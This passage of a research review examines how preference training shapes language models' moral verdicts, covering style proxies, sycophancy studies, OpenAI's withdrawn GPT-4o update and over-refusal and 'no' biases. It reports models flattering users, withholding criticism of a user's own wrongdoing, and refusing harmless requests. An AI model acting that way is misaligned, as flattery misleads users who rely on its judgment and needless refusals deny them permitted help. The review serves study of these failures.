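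Researchers can also miss a real effect if they average the correlation across questions. Hedged answers might lean towards "permissible" on questions about lying and towards "not permissible" on questions about assisted dying. The average correlation between hedging and verdict could then be zero, even though a bonus for hedging shifts the verdicts on both topics. Researchers therefore need to estimate the correlation separately for each question, or at least for each type of question.

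Reweighting depends on how style and moral stance are correlated in the answers the reference policy itself would give, while proxy learning depends on their correlation in the pairs that trained the reward model. Those pairs often come from other models that write differently, so a dataset might show no correlation even when the answers of the model in training show a strong one.

The argument about prompts holds exactly only for the optimal policy. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns on one subject can affect its answers on another. Some influences may also not be visible in the preference pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to agree with users can pass to a second model through pairs with neutral content. In one test with the small model OLMo 3, six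 other training methods that contrast good answers with bad ones produced at least as much of this agreement as DPO did. If so, an audit of a dataset's visible features could find no correlation and still miss such an influence.

### A political lean in reward models trained on facts

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, the closest experiment to date, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of the open model Pythia and four datasets of facts, after removing the few explicitly political items they found. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements got higher rewards on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of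 model and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left.

Style might explain why the reward models leaned left. If "not" is more common both in false statements and in right-leaning ones, a reward model that learned to penalize "not" would lean left without having learned anything about politics. Fulay and colleagues tested this by training an n-gram baseline, a simple classifier that uses only single words and sequences of two or three words, on the same data. If the baseline also leaned left, wording could account for the reward models' lean.

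| Training data | What it contains | Political items found | Did the n-gram baseline show the same lean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated statements | 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini | Under 1% | Yes |
| TruthfulQA | Questions designed to draw out false answers | About 2% | No clear relationship |
| FEVER | Claims about people, places and things, from Wikipedia | Under 1% | No clear relationship |
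| SciQ | Science questions | Under 1% | No clear relationship |

Fulay and colleagues conclude that style is the most likely explanation for the lean on the generated statements but does not explain most of the lean overall. The positive result is probably more informative than the three negative ones. It suggests that rewarding truth can produce a lean on an unrelated subject because of wording, which is a kind of proxy learning. The negative results show only that short word sequences were not responsible. A neural reward model can also pick up confidence, formality or a constructive tone that runs through a whole sentence, and the baseline would mostly miss these.

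The political statements are another weak point. Fulay and colleagues say they told GPT-3.5 to match each pair in style and length, but the prompt they print contains no such instruction, and they admit they cannot rule out a systematic difference in style. In one of their sample pairs, the left-leaning statement is positive (clean energy will create jobs), while the right-leaning one is negative (subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money). A reward model that favors positive wording would score the first higher regardless of what it had learned about energy.

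Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left, though not on every topic. In the regression, right-leaning statements scored about 1.4 points lower than left-leaning ones on climate change and about 0.1 points higher on taxation. The models trained on facts favoured the right-leaning side on the death penalty, the closest of these topics to a moral verdict, and the left-leaning side on labor unions. A single stylistic preference could produce this pattern if its correlation with stance varied by topic. Knowledge from pretraining about which side tends to make which kind of claim could also produce it. Fulay and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

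Nobody seems to have repeated the n-gram check since. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven reward models, including two that Fulay and colleagues had used, but it used different questions and did not control for style. Each model scored the possible answers to 493 survey questions. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The models differed in how well they matched people in general, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

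A simple left-wing lean does not easily explain this result, which may be partly due to the measure itself. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the options gives each a similar percentage, so it will most closely match a group whose members disagree with one another. Groups with more extreme political ideologies tended to match less well, which fits this explanation.

Survey options are short and leave little room for differences in tone, so Elle's results suggest that reward models attach some value to stances directly. The results can't show where that value came from. It could come from the raters' own opinions, from the pretraining text, or from a stance acting as a proxy for a style that raters liked. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group had only small effects and often made the match with that group worse, so a developer probably can't correct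 such a stance with a prompt.

### What real preference data contain

Either mechanism requires raters to have consistent tastes in style. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such tastes in seven datasets without deciding beforehand which features to test. For each pair of answers, they converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtracted one from the other. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks data down into a few recurring components, to find up to 32 features per dataset, about four of which were present in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning when length stayed the same.

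LMArena collects votes from visitors to a chatbot comparison site. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The raters for PRISM and Community Alignment discussed topics related to their values.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
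| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing without criticism | +12 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

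Many of these effects are far larger than the 55 percent preference that was enough to transform the tone in the worked example. But they differ in direction, since raters in HH-RLHF and Reddit voters tend to favour directness, while PRISM's raters penalize definitive opinions. If hedged answers say "permissible" less often, training on PRISM might make a model stricter and training on HH-RLHF might make it more lenient. A developer who mixed the two could cancel part of the effect without knowing it existed.

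After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that the raters behind the sustainability figure were rejecting answers that brought up the environment where it had nothing to do with the question. Three quarters of the raters in that dataset described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, which makes a moral objection to sustainability less likely. But the figure looks like a moral stance, and a reward model could easily learn it as one. Movva and colleagues worry that the model would then penalize environmental concerns in general, even where they are relevant, though they did not train a model to test this. The risk is the same as in proxy learning, with irrelevance in place of style.

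PRISM's answers came from 21 models and vary mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from one model that researchers had asked for diverse values, so the values vary while the style stays fairly constant. Style and stance can be correlated only if both vary within the same pairs, so PRISM seems the better place to look for a correlation, at least on topics like abortion where its answers sometimes take a side.

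Movva and colleagues' main results relate each feature to the raters' choices, not style features to value features. Nobody else appears to have measured the correlation between style and verdict among answers to the same moral question. The closest figures come from Lamparth and colleagues, who compared the lengths of answers to Reddit posters. Endorsements were about 125 characters shorter than other answers, but the gap for a two-way verdict was only 15 characters.

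The difference between those two figures matters a good deal. Suppose the gaps hold among answers to the same post, and lengths follow a bell curve with an assumed standard deviation of 500 characters. A length bonus that made the average answer 500 characters longer would then reduce endorsements from 50 percent to about 44 percent, but change the two-way verdict by less than one point.

A developer could replace these assumptions with measurements before training. They would sample a few hundred answers from the reference policy to each of many moral questions, and label each answer's style and verdict separately. The reweighting formula then predicts how far each verdict should move for a given change in style. Any larger movement after training would need another explanation, such as proxy learning or raters who cared about the verdict itself.

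## Agreement with the user and its effect on moral verdicts

A reward for length favours long answers whatever they advise, whereas a reward for agreement favours the user's own stance. If one user writes that a friend's theft should be reported to the charity's board and another writes that it is better to keep quiet, a model trained to agree will tend to side with each of them. This can happen even if the raters behind that training have no preference between reporting and silence.

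A language model can give two verdicts on the same case. Its *default verdict* is the one it gives when the prompt doesn't show what the user thinks or whose side the user is on. Its *user-conditioned verdict* is the one it gives when the prompt does show this. Sycophancy, which is agreeing with a view because the user holds it, creates a gap between the two verdicts, and training could widen that gap without changing the default verdict.

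### How a bonus for agreement works

Suppose the reward model gives a bonus to any answer that agrees with the user, and the verdict doesn't otherwise affect the reward. If the prompt doesn't reveal the user's view, no answer can get the bonus, so the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's mix of verdicts. If it does, the odds of agreeing with that view go up. In the example below, the reference policy advises reporting the theft in 80 answers out of 100, whatever the user thinks. Raters choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time and β is 0.1, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 58.

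| View in the user's message | Advises reporting before training | Advises reporting after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| The user should report the theft | 80% | over 99% |
| The user should keep quiet | 80% | 6% |

In a real network, training on some prompts affects the answers to others, so the default verdict might not stay fixed. Users who describe their own conduct probably tend to defend it, so agreeing with them would usually mean excusing the act. From ratings of such conversations, a reward model could learn to reward excuses in general. The default verdict would then become more lenient too, through proxy learning.

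Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much agreement changes for any reward. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for training on ratings.) With β as the strength of the KL penalty, their result reads:

$$P^*(\text{agree}) - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here $p$ is the reference policy's probability of agreeing with the user, $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its other answers. Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ keeps the change small when the reference policy is nearly certain of its verdict. If the model in the example had originally agreed with the user who wanted to keep quiet in only 1 of 10,000 answers, training would have raised this to about 60 in 10,000.

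A reward model can learn how much to reward agreement only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a disagreeing one. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of choosing them, averaged over such pairs, are positive. This average can be negative even if raters favour agreement in most pairs. For example, it is negative if they choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth. Shapira and colleagues also point out that the bias toward agreement can favour users on both sides of an issue, so collecting ratings from a politically balanced set of conversations would not remove it.

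The researchers tested the theory on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the error had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement with the user became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

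On factual questions, the reward models favoured correcting the user more often than not. They might favour agreement more often on moral questions, where there is less to weigh against the user's opinion, but the experiment didn't include any. The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is also easier to apply to factual questions. It subtracts a penalty for agreement whenever the user's belief is false, so to use it on moral questions a developer would have to decide which users' moral views are false.

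### Early evidence and where agreement comes from

Perez and colleagues made sycophancy a standard thing to measure with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In their questions, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on politics, philosophy or language processing research. Chat models tended to repeat the user's view. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, holding truthfulness and other qualities constant.

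Many researchers have since treated ratings as the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. On the questions from Perez and colleagues, the base models already agreed with the user 71 to 72 percent of the time. If the users' views were evenly balanced, a model that ignored those views would agree about half the time. Supervised fine-tuning raised the figure to 80 to 92 percent, and after preference optimization it was 82 to 92 percent.

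Preference optimization raised sycophancy scores in four of nine comparisons across three tests, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion questions after fine-tuning was about 12 points. It came after preference optimization, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

This weakens the case that preference optimization makes models agree with users, but raters' preferences could still contribute, because the example answers in supervised fine-tuning can come from models already trained on ratings. Shapira and colleagues also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic on their factual questions than the fine-tuned model it started from. The opinion questions always reveal the user's view, so a change in the score can't show whether the model's default answer has changed. The main summary by Yang and colleagues also includes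 a test of personal advice, but for that test it averages measures of tone and framing and leaves out verdicts.

### Telling a conflict from both sides

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, measured verdicts more directly. They count an answer as sycophantic if it does too much to protect the user's *face*, a sociological term for the image of themselves that people want others to accept. An answer can do this by validating the user's feelings, being indirect, accepting a doubtful premise, or telling the user they are morally in the right. The first two are surface features, and only the last is a moral verdict.

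The moral test uses stories from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote "You're the Asshole" (YTA) or "Not the Asshole" (NTA). Cheng and colleagues took posts that the forum had voted "NTA" and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's perspective, which gave 1,591 pairs. They told each model to answer only "YTA" or "NTA" and counted how often it answered "NTA" to both versions.

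On average, the 11 models cleared both parties in 48 percent of pairs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15 percent, GPT-5 in 22 percent and GPT-4o in 40 percent, while the seven open-weight models ranged from 49 to 68 percent. Comparing both sides has an advantage over comparing a model with the forum's vote, because a model that merely had different moral standards from Reddit's would condemn the other party rather than clear both.

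According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), siding with both users is the clearest sign of excessive accommodation because it requires inconsistent moral judgments. But a model can side with both for other reasons. One that ignored the stories and answered "NTA" at random 69 percent of the time would clear both parties in about 48 percent of pairs. A model could also clear both because it is lenient or, as Huang's yes–no results suggest, because it is biased toward the label itself. Two people can also describe a quarrel so differently that a fair listener who heard only one account would believe it, whichever one it was.

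The automatic retelling makes that last possibility more likely. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a course project from early 2026, Alexis Wang found that 52 percent of the retold posts had lost important details. Restricting the test to faithful retellings lowered the rate by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial.

Another worry is the wording of the question, because Cheng and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to turn "Am I the asshole" into "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" If a retold post ends this way, "NTA" clears the other party, who is the original narrator, so a model that answers "NTA" to both versions is consistent. At least one retold post they print asks about the narrator's own conduct instead, so it is unclear how many pairs have this problem.

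If models clear both parties to please the user, they should do it less when the user is neither party. Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy this way, by rewriting the posts in the third person.

| Model | "NTA" to both sides, first person | "NTA" to both sides, third person | Validates both sides, first person | Validates both sides, third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% | 69% | 29% |
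| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% | 64% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 68% | 57% | 4% |

The comforting tone largely disappeared, partly as expected when there is no longer a user to comfort, but the verdicts hardly changed. For these three models, most of the score therefore seems to come from leniency, a pull towards "NTA" or belief in whichever account is in the prompt, rather than from deference to the user. However, a third-person account can still be one-sided, and on a different set of questions some models still addressed the user as "you" after the rewrite.

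Training can separate tone from verdict in the same way. Cheng and colleagues used DPO to make Llama 3 8B less indirect. The share of pairs in which it was indirect with both sides fell from 54 to 4 percent, but the share in which it cleared both sides rose from 68 to 75 percent.

Cheng and colleagues also examined preference data to see what raters reward. In pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice, the preferred answers validated the user 38 percent of the time and the rejected ones 33 percent. The preferred answers were indirect 58 percent of the time and the rejected ones 54 percent. Preferred answers were no more likely to accept the user's framing. These preferences are small, though training with a weak KL penalty could magnify them, and they concern the manner of the answers. Cheng and colleagues did not compare the verdicts of the preferred and rejected answers, which would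 have shown whether raters reward moral agreement itself.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer explanation on May 2.

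OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the primary reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

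A thumbs-up usually comes from the person who wrote the prompt, not from a contractor rating a stranger's conversation. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users' ratings of their own conversations produce more sycophancy, because people tend to reward answers that match their own beliefs. The OpenAI update fits this conjecture but is poor evidence for it, because the update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI published no comparison with the thumbs signal removed.

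OpenAI does not report measuring the model's moral verdicts before or after the update. Its offline evaluations looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the model, and none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. OpenAI says the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Urging someone to act goes beyond tone, but without a test on fixed cases nobody can say how often the model's moral advice changed. The ELEPHANT results don't show this either, because Cheng and colleagues tested the November 2024 release of GPT-4o.

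### Changed verdicts or withheld ones

This evidence may show that a surface bias has changed models' moral verdicts, since raters and users like agreement and models tell people that they did nothing wrong. It may instead show that a model defers to the user in what it says, while its default verdict is unchanged.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing the two verdicts in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They gave seven models the same 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in two ways. In one, the prompt asked the model to comment on a narrator's actions, and they took the majority verdict over five wordings. In the other, the model received only the post, as a message from the user. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each reply implied that the person had acted wrongly.

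One post came from a juror who recognized the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it, pushed the jury during deliberations and was pleased when the man got 18 years. The model described these actions as highly unethical and potentially illegal when it was asked about the narrator, but when the user sent the post as their own message, it responded that disclosing the connection "might have been beneficial".

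The models withheld between 27.7 and 46.3 percent of their negative verdicts when they answered the user directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the narrator at fault in 94 percent of posts but implied this to the user in about 68 percent. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 87.5 and about 47 percent. Random variation would have produced changes in both directions, but only 4 percent of Llama's favourable verdicts turned negative, and none of Claude's did.

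Most of this fits the deference reading. The models were able to condemn the act, since they did so when someone else had committed it. Telling a model that the user had been lonely or distressed generally widened the gap, by 17 to 25 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models often avoided criticism by taking no position rather than by endorsing what the user had done. A user's loneliness is a decent reason to phrase criticism gently, but it does not affect whether the user wronged someone.

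However, only the prompts about a narrator asked for an evaluation. Someone who posts a story without a question may get sympathy because they didn't ask for a judgment, and Li and colleagues counted a reply with no implied criticism as "NTA". When Cheng and colleagues demanded a one-word verdict in both forms, changing to the third person made little difference. The two studies used different posts, but both tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B in these comparisons. Together, the results suggest that much of the gap Li and colleagues found consists of verdicts the models would have given if asked.

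How a user expresses a view also matters. On cases from the same forum, *SWAY* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet a sycophancy score near zero when the user hints at a view in a question and 0.40 when the user states it as a forceful instruction. A single sycophancy rate for a model therefore depends heavily on the wording of the user's lines in the test.

The larger gap in the evidence is that Li and colleagues compared each finished model only with itself, so their results can't show whether its default verdicts were harsher or kinder before it learned from ratings. A model might both defer to the user and have acquired a more lenient default, as in the proxy-learning case.

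To distinguish deference to the user, general leniency and a changed default verdict, a researcher could write three versions of each conflict with the same facts, one told by each party and one by a neutral observer. For every version, the researcher would explicitly ask a model whether each party acted wrongly, both before and after training it on ratings that favour agreement. Suppose the model initially faults one party in 60 percent of answers to the neutral version. If that figure stays at 60 while the answers to the two parties diverge, the model has learned to defer to the user. If it falls to 40 and the model also faults the other party less often, the training has made it more lenient to everyone. If it falls to 40 and the model faults the other party more often, its default verdict has shifted against that party.

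The simulated mailbox would also help here, because a model that reassures the user but writes to the charity's board has kept its verdict in practice.

The debunking argument applies to user-conditioned verdicts whatever the answer is. The user's wish for approval is irrelevant to whether the juror acted wrongly, and a loss of 28 to 46 percent of negative verdicts is well above the 20 percent instability that Demaree-Cotton was inclined to accept in human judgments. How much of the loss is due to raters is less certain, given how sycophantic the models already were before preference optimization. Users would also find it hard to correct for the sycophancy. Stanford (2026), describing a related study, reports that models rarely told users outright that they were "right" and mostly used neutral, academic-sounding language. Participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as objective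 equally often.

Someone who wants the default verdict can present the story as a stranger's and ask directly who was wrong. This should correct the verdict if the only problem is deference to the user, but if training has also made the default more lenient, the verdict on the stranger will still be too lenient.

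## Caution in answering and judgments of permissibility

A reward for agreeing with users would mostly make a model's verdicts more lenient, because users tend to defend what they did, while a reward for caution might make them stricter. Suppose a user asks whether to give a kidney to a stranger. The model could say that it can't advise on medical decisions, advise against donating because the user has high blood pressure and two small children, or say that donating would be wrong because the user's duty to the children comes first. A rater who likes caution might prefer any of these to an enthusiastic yes.

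Only the reply about the children's claims calls the act impermissible. Someone can advise a friend not to donate and still think the donation permissible, even admirable. A model that declines to answer gives no verdict. So raters' caution could make a model decline more questions, or recommend fewer risky acts, without making it judge more acts wrong.

The raters Movva and colleagues studied mostly penalized cautious responses that refused a request or withheld an opinion. But developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a reward model can also reward refusals of harmless requests that look similar.

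### Refusing a request and judging it harmful

*Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, because it resembles a harmful one. Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench contain many such prompts, and researchers count how many a model refuses. The count doesn't show why the model refused. It may have mistaken the request for a dangerous one, or it may have refused a request it would have classed as harmless if asked.

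Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the internal activations of three small chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families and found that the models represented the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. When the models refused a harmless request, their representation of its harmfulness was on average closer to that of other harmless requests, while their representation of refusal was closer to that of harmful requests they had refused. The models seem to have classified the request as harmless and refused it anyway.

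Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on how the models represented harmfulness. If training for caution works the same way, a developer could make a model refuse far more often without changing what it considers harmful. The study didn't test this, and it didn't track the representations through the original training.

The harmfulness of a request is also different from the wrongness of an act. Helping someone write a polite message to cancel a visit to a sick aunt harms nobody, though cancelling may be wrong. The results therefore make it plausible that a model's refusals can differ from its moral verdicts, but they are not evidence about the verdicts themselves.

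Refusals can distort a measurement of verdicts even if the researcher leaves them out. Suppose a model answers 100 moral questions and calls the act permissible in 60 of them. After training, it declines 20 of those 60 because they mention drugs or weapons, and answers the rest as before. It now calls the act permissible in 40 of 80 answers, or 50 percent instead of 60. The model looks stricter, although none of its verdicts changed. Comparing only the questions it answered both times would avoid this error.

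Researchers can also ask again when a model declines to answer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude's Sonnet model occasionally declined a dilemma on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences, so the researchers asked the model to choose from the available options and recorded the reply. This gets an answer, but a model made to choose may just pick a label, as Oh and Demberg's small Llama model did.

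### Four studies of inaction and "no"

People tend to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm allowed by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call *omission bias*. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, a replication of earlier work, found that people also saw harmful acts as more intentional and more closely linked to the outcome than harmful omissions (d = 0.21 to 0.58). It is reasonable to care about intention in ethics, so this tendency may not be entirely a mistake.

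Many standard dilemmas can't isolate a reluctance to intervene. In the usual trolley problem, saving more lives requires the participant to act, so a refusal could reflect either that reluctance or a moral rule against killing, as *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes. One solution is to include cases where a moral rule favours acting and a comparison of costs and benefits favours doing nothing. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* does this for 13 dilemmas based on historical events.

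In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people in three studies and looked for the source of the differences in a fourth. They asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a participant would.

Their first study compared four models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). Thirteen of the dilemmas set cost–benefit reasoning against a moral rule, in cases such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The models endorsed inaction more than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

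The other nine set self-interest against the common good, for instance by asking whether to save water in a drought. On these the models were more altruistic than people, partly because they preferred inaction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25 percent of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. They would thus almost always tell someone to stay in a job that the person hates but that helps many people.

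The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas and found another bias. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice changed with the wording of the question. 404 Media illustrates this with a user who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether the user should leave the call to help and when asked whether the user should stay on it. The third study, with 491 people, replicated both findings using everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. Swapping the question for its opposite changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

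A preference for inaction wouldn't produce the answers about the roommate, because a model with that preference would say "no" to leaving the call and "yes" to staying on it. Answering "no" to both gives advice the user can't follow, since they must either leave or stay. In that pair, the bias is towards the word "no" or towards rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang later found that the largest biases of this kind came from the word and its position on the page. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was the only model that didn't lean towards "no".

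These answers also don't show that the models judge it wrong to act. Cheung and colleagues mostly report what the models would do or advise, and a model can advise against quitting a job without judging it impermissible to quit.

### The base model, the chat model and Centaur

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared the base model of Llama 3.1 with the chat version and with Centaur, a version that researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chat version showed strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no", while the base model and Centaur did not.

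According to the published abstract, the biases likely arise when developers fine-tune models to be chatbots. In his comments to Dolan, Maier goes further and blames efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour. He adds that asking people how much they like a model's answers is not enough to detect such biases.

The comparison supports the more cautious version. All three models share the same pretraining, so pretraining alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce the biases in this test. Centaur was also fine-tuned, so not just any fine-tuning is enough either. Something about how Meta turned Llama into an assistant probably matters.

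The models' biases toward "no" and toward inaction may not come from raters' liking for caution. If the example answers in supervised fine-tuning often warn people against drastic steps, a model could learn to favour inaction by imitation, before anyone rates its answers. Cheung and colleagues compared finished models, so they can't say at which stage the biases appeared. They also didn't show that raters comparing two answers preferred "no" to "yes", or inaction to action.

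Centaur is a less informative control than it looks. It was trained on people's choices in experiments, and people in these studies had little or no bias towards "no", so a model that predicts such choices well ought to have little bias too. The result shows that a different training target gives different behaviour, but it doesn't identify which part of chat training causes the bias.

Chat training may also have made an existing pull easier to see. In Huang's formula, the same pull produces a response bias of 0.64 in a decisive model with no stance either way (s = 0.2), but only about 0.07 in one whose answers are close to random (s = 2). Base models often answer dilemmas erratically. If this one did, training could have raised the measured bias from about 0.07 to 0.64 just by making the answers more decisive.

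There is some evidence that preference training makes models give more definite answers. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) found that most models gave varied answers to ambiguous dilemmas, but four large commercial models with extensive training on human preferences consistently recommended one action however the question was phrased. These four also tended to recommend the same actions as each other. This doesn't look like a general increase in caution, although the four models differed from the rest in more than their preference training.

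### A similar pull in questions about contracts

Moral caution is a poor explanation for a model's lean towards "no" on questions with no moral content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five chat models on legal texts, with questions such as whether a contract clause is valid or void. Some tasks were purely linguistic, like deciding whether a sentence is a definition. In English, changing "valid or void?" to a yes/no question about validity increased the number of answers that meant "void", or its equivalent in the other tasks, by 31 to 203 percent. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

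Braun also asked whether the model *disagreed* that the clause was valid, so that "no" meant "valid". He concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no" whatever it means, but his counts don't support this well. He compares the "no" answers to this question with the "void" answers to the neutral one, which have the opposite meaning. A fairer comparison is with the neutral "valid" answers, and all five models gave fewer "no" answers than "valid" ones. Llama 3.1 8B gave 2,915 answers meaning "valid" to the neutral question, but answered "no" to the reversed question only 1,390 times.

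Every yes/no wording made all five models more likely to reject the proposition about the text than the neutral question did. The neutral question always listed "valid" before "void", so some of the change may come from removing a bias towards the first option. Either way, models can become more negative when a question changes form, even when the question is about a contract's wording.

### An injured deer and two ways to say no

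To compare acting with doing nothing, a test needs two situations in which opposite choices lead to the same outcome. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 such pairs in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, the user has hit a deer with a car, and the deer is lying on the road in pain. A friend who knows how to euthanize deer is there. In the *action frame*, the friend waits for instructions, and the model must say whether it will have the friend euthanize the deer. In the *omission frame*, the friend is about to euthanize the deer, and the model must say whether it will stop the friend.

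Answering "no" in the action frame leaves the deer alive and suffering, while answering "no" in the omission frame lets it die quickly. No view about which outcome is better can justify both answers. Someone who thinks a quick death is better than continued suffering should answer "yes" in the action frame and "no" in the omission frame, and someone who thinks it is worse should give the opposite answers.

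Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers to a pair of questions as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias. They started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from the existing MoralChoice collection and had a model rewrite each as a pair. Another model then answered the pairs in five roles, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. Lee and colleagues kept a pair if at least one role consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. The set therefore consists of hard cases, and the rates would be lower on ordinary ones. The eight main models averaged about 12 percent omission bias on random samples of equal size from the rejected pairs, compared with 30 percent on the chosen pairs.

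The table gives results for the eight models, both when they answered directly and when they reasoned step by step beforehand.

| Model | "No" to both, direct | "Yes" to both, direct | "No" to both, with reasoning | "Yes" to both, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 10% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 4% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 38% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 9% | 17% |
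| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 7% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 27% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 4% | 18% |

In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Among five additional models, the bias ranged from 6 percent for GPT-4o to 25 percent for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18 percent. But for GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, pairs with two "yes" answers outnumbered those with two "no" answers, which would be unexpected if raters' caution made chat models passive in general.

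The design can't distinguish a pull towards inaction from a pull towards "no", because "no" means inaction in both frames. Adding two questions would separate them:

| If nobody intervenes | Question | A model that favours inaction | A model that favours "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deer goes on suffering | Will you have your friend euthanize it? | No | No |
| The deer goes on suffering | Will you leave it as it is? | Yes | No |
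| The friend euthanizes it | Will you stop your friend? | No | No |
| The friend euthanizes it | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | No |

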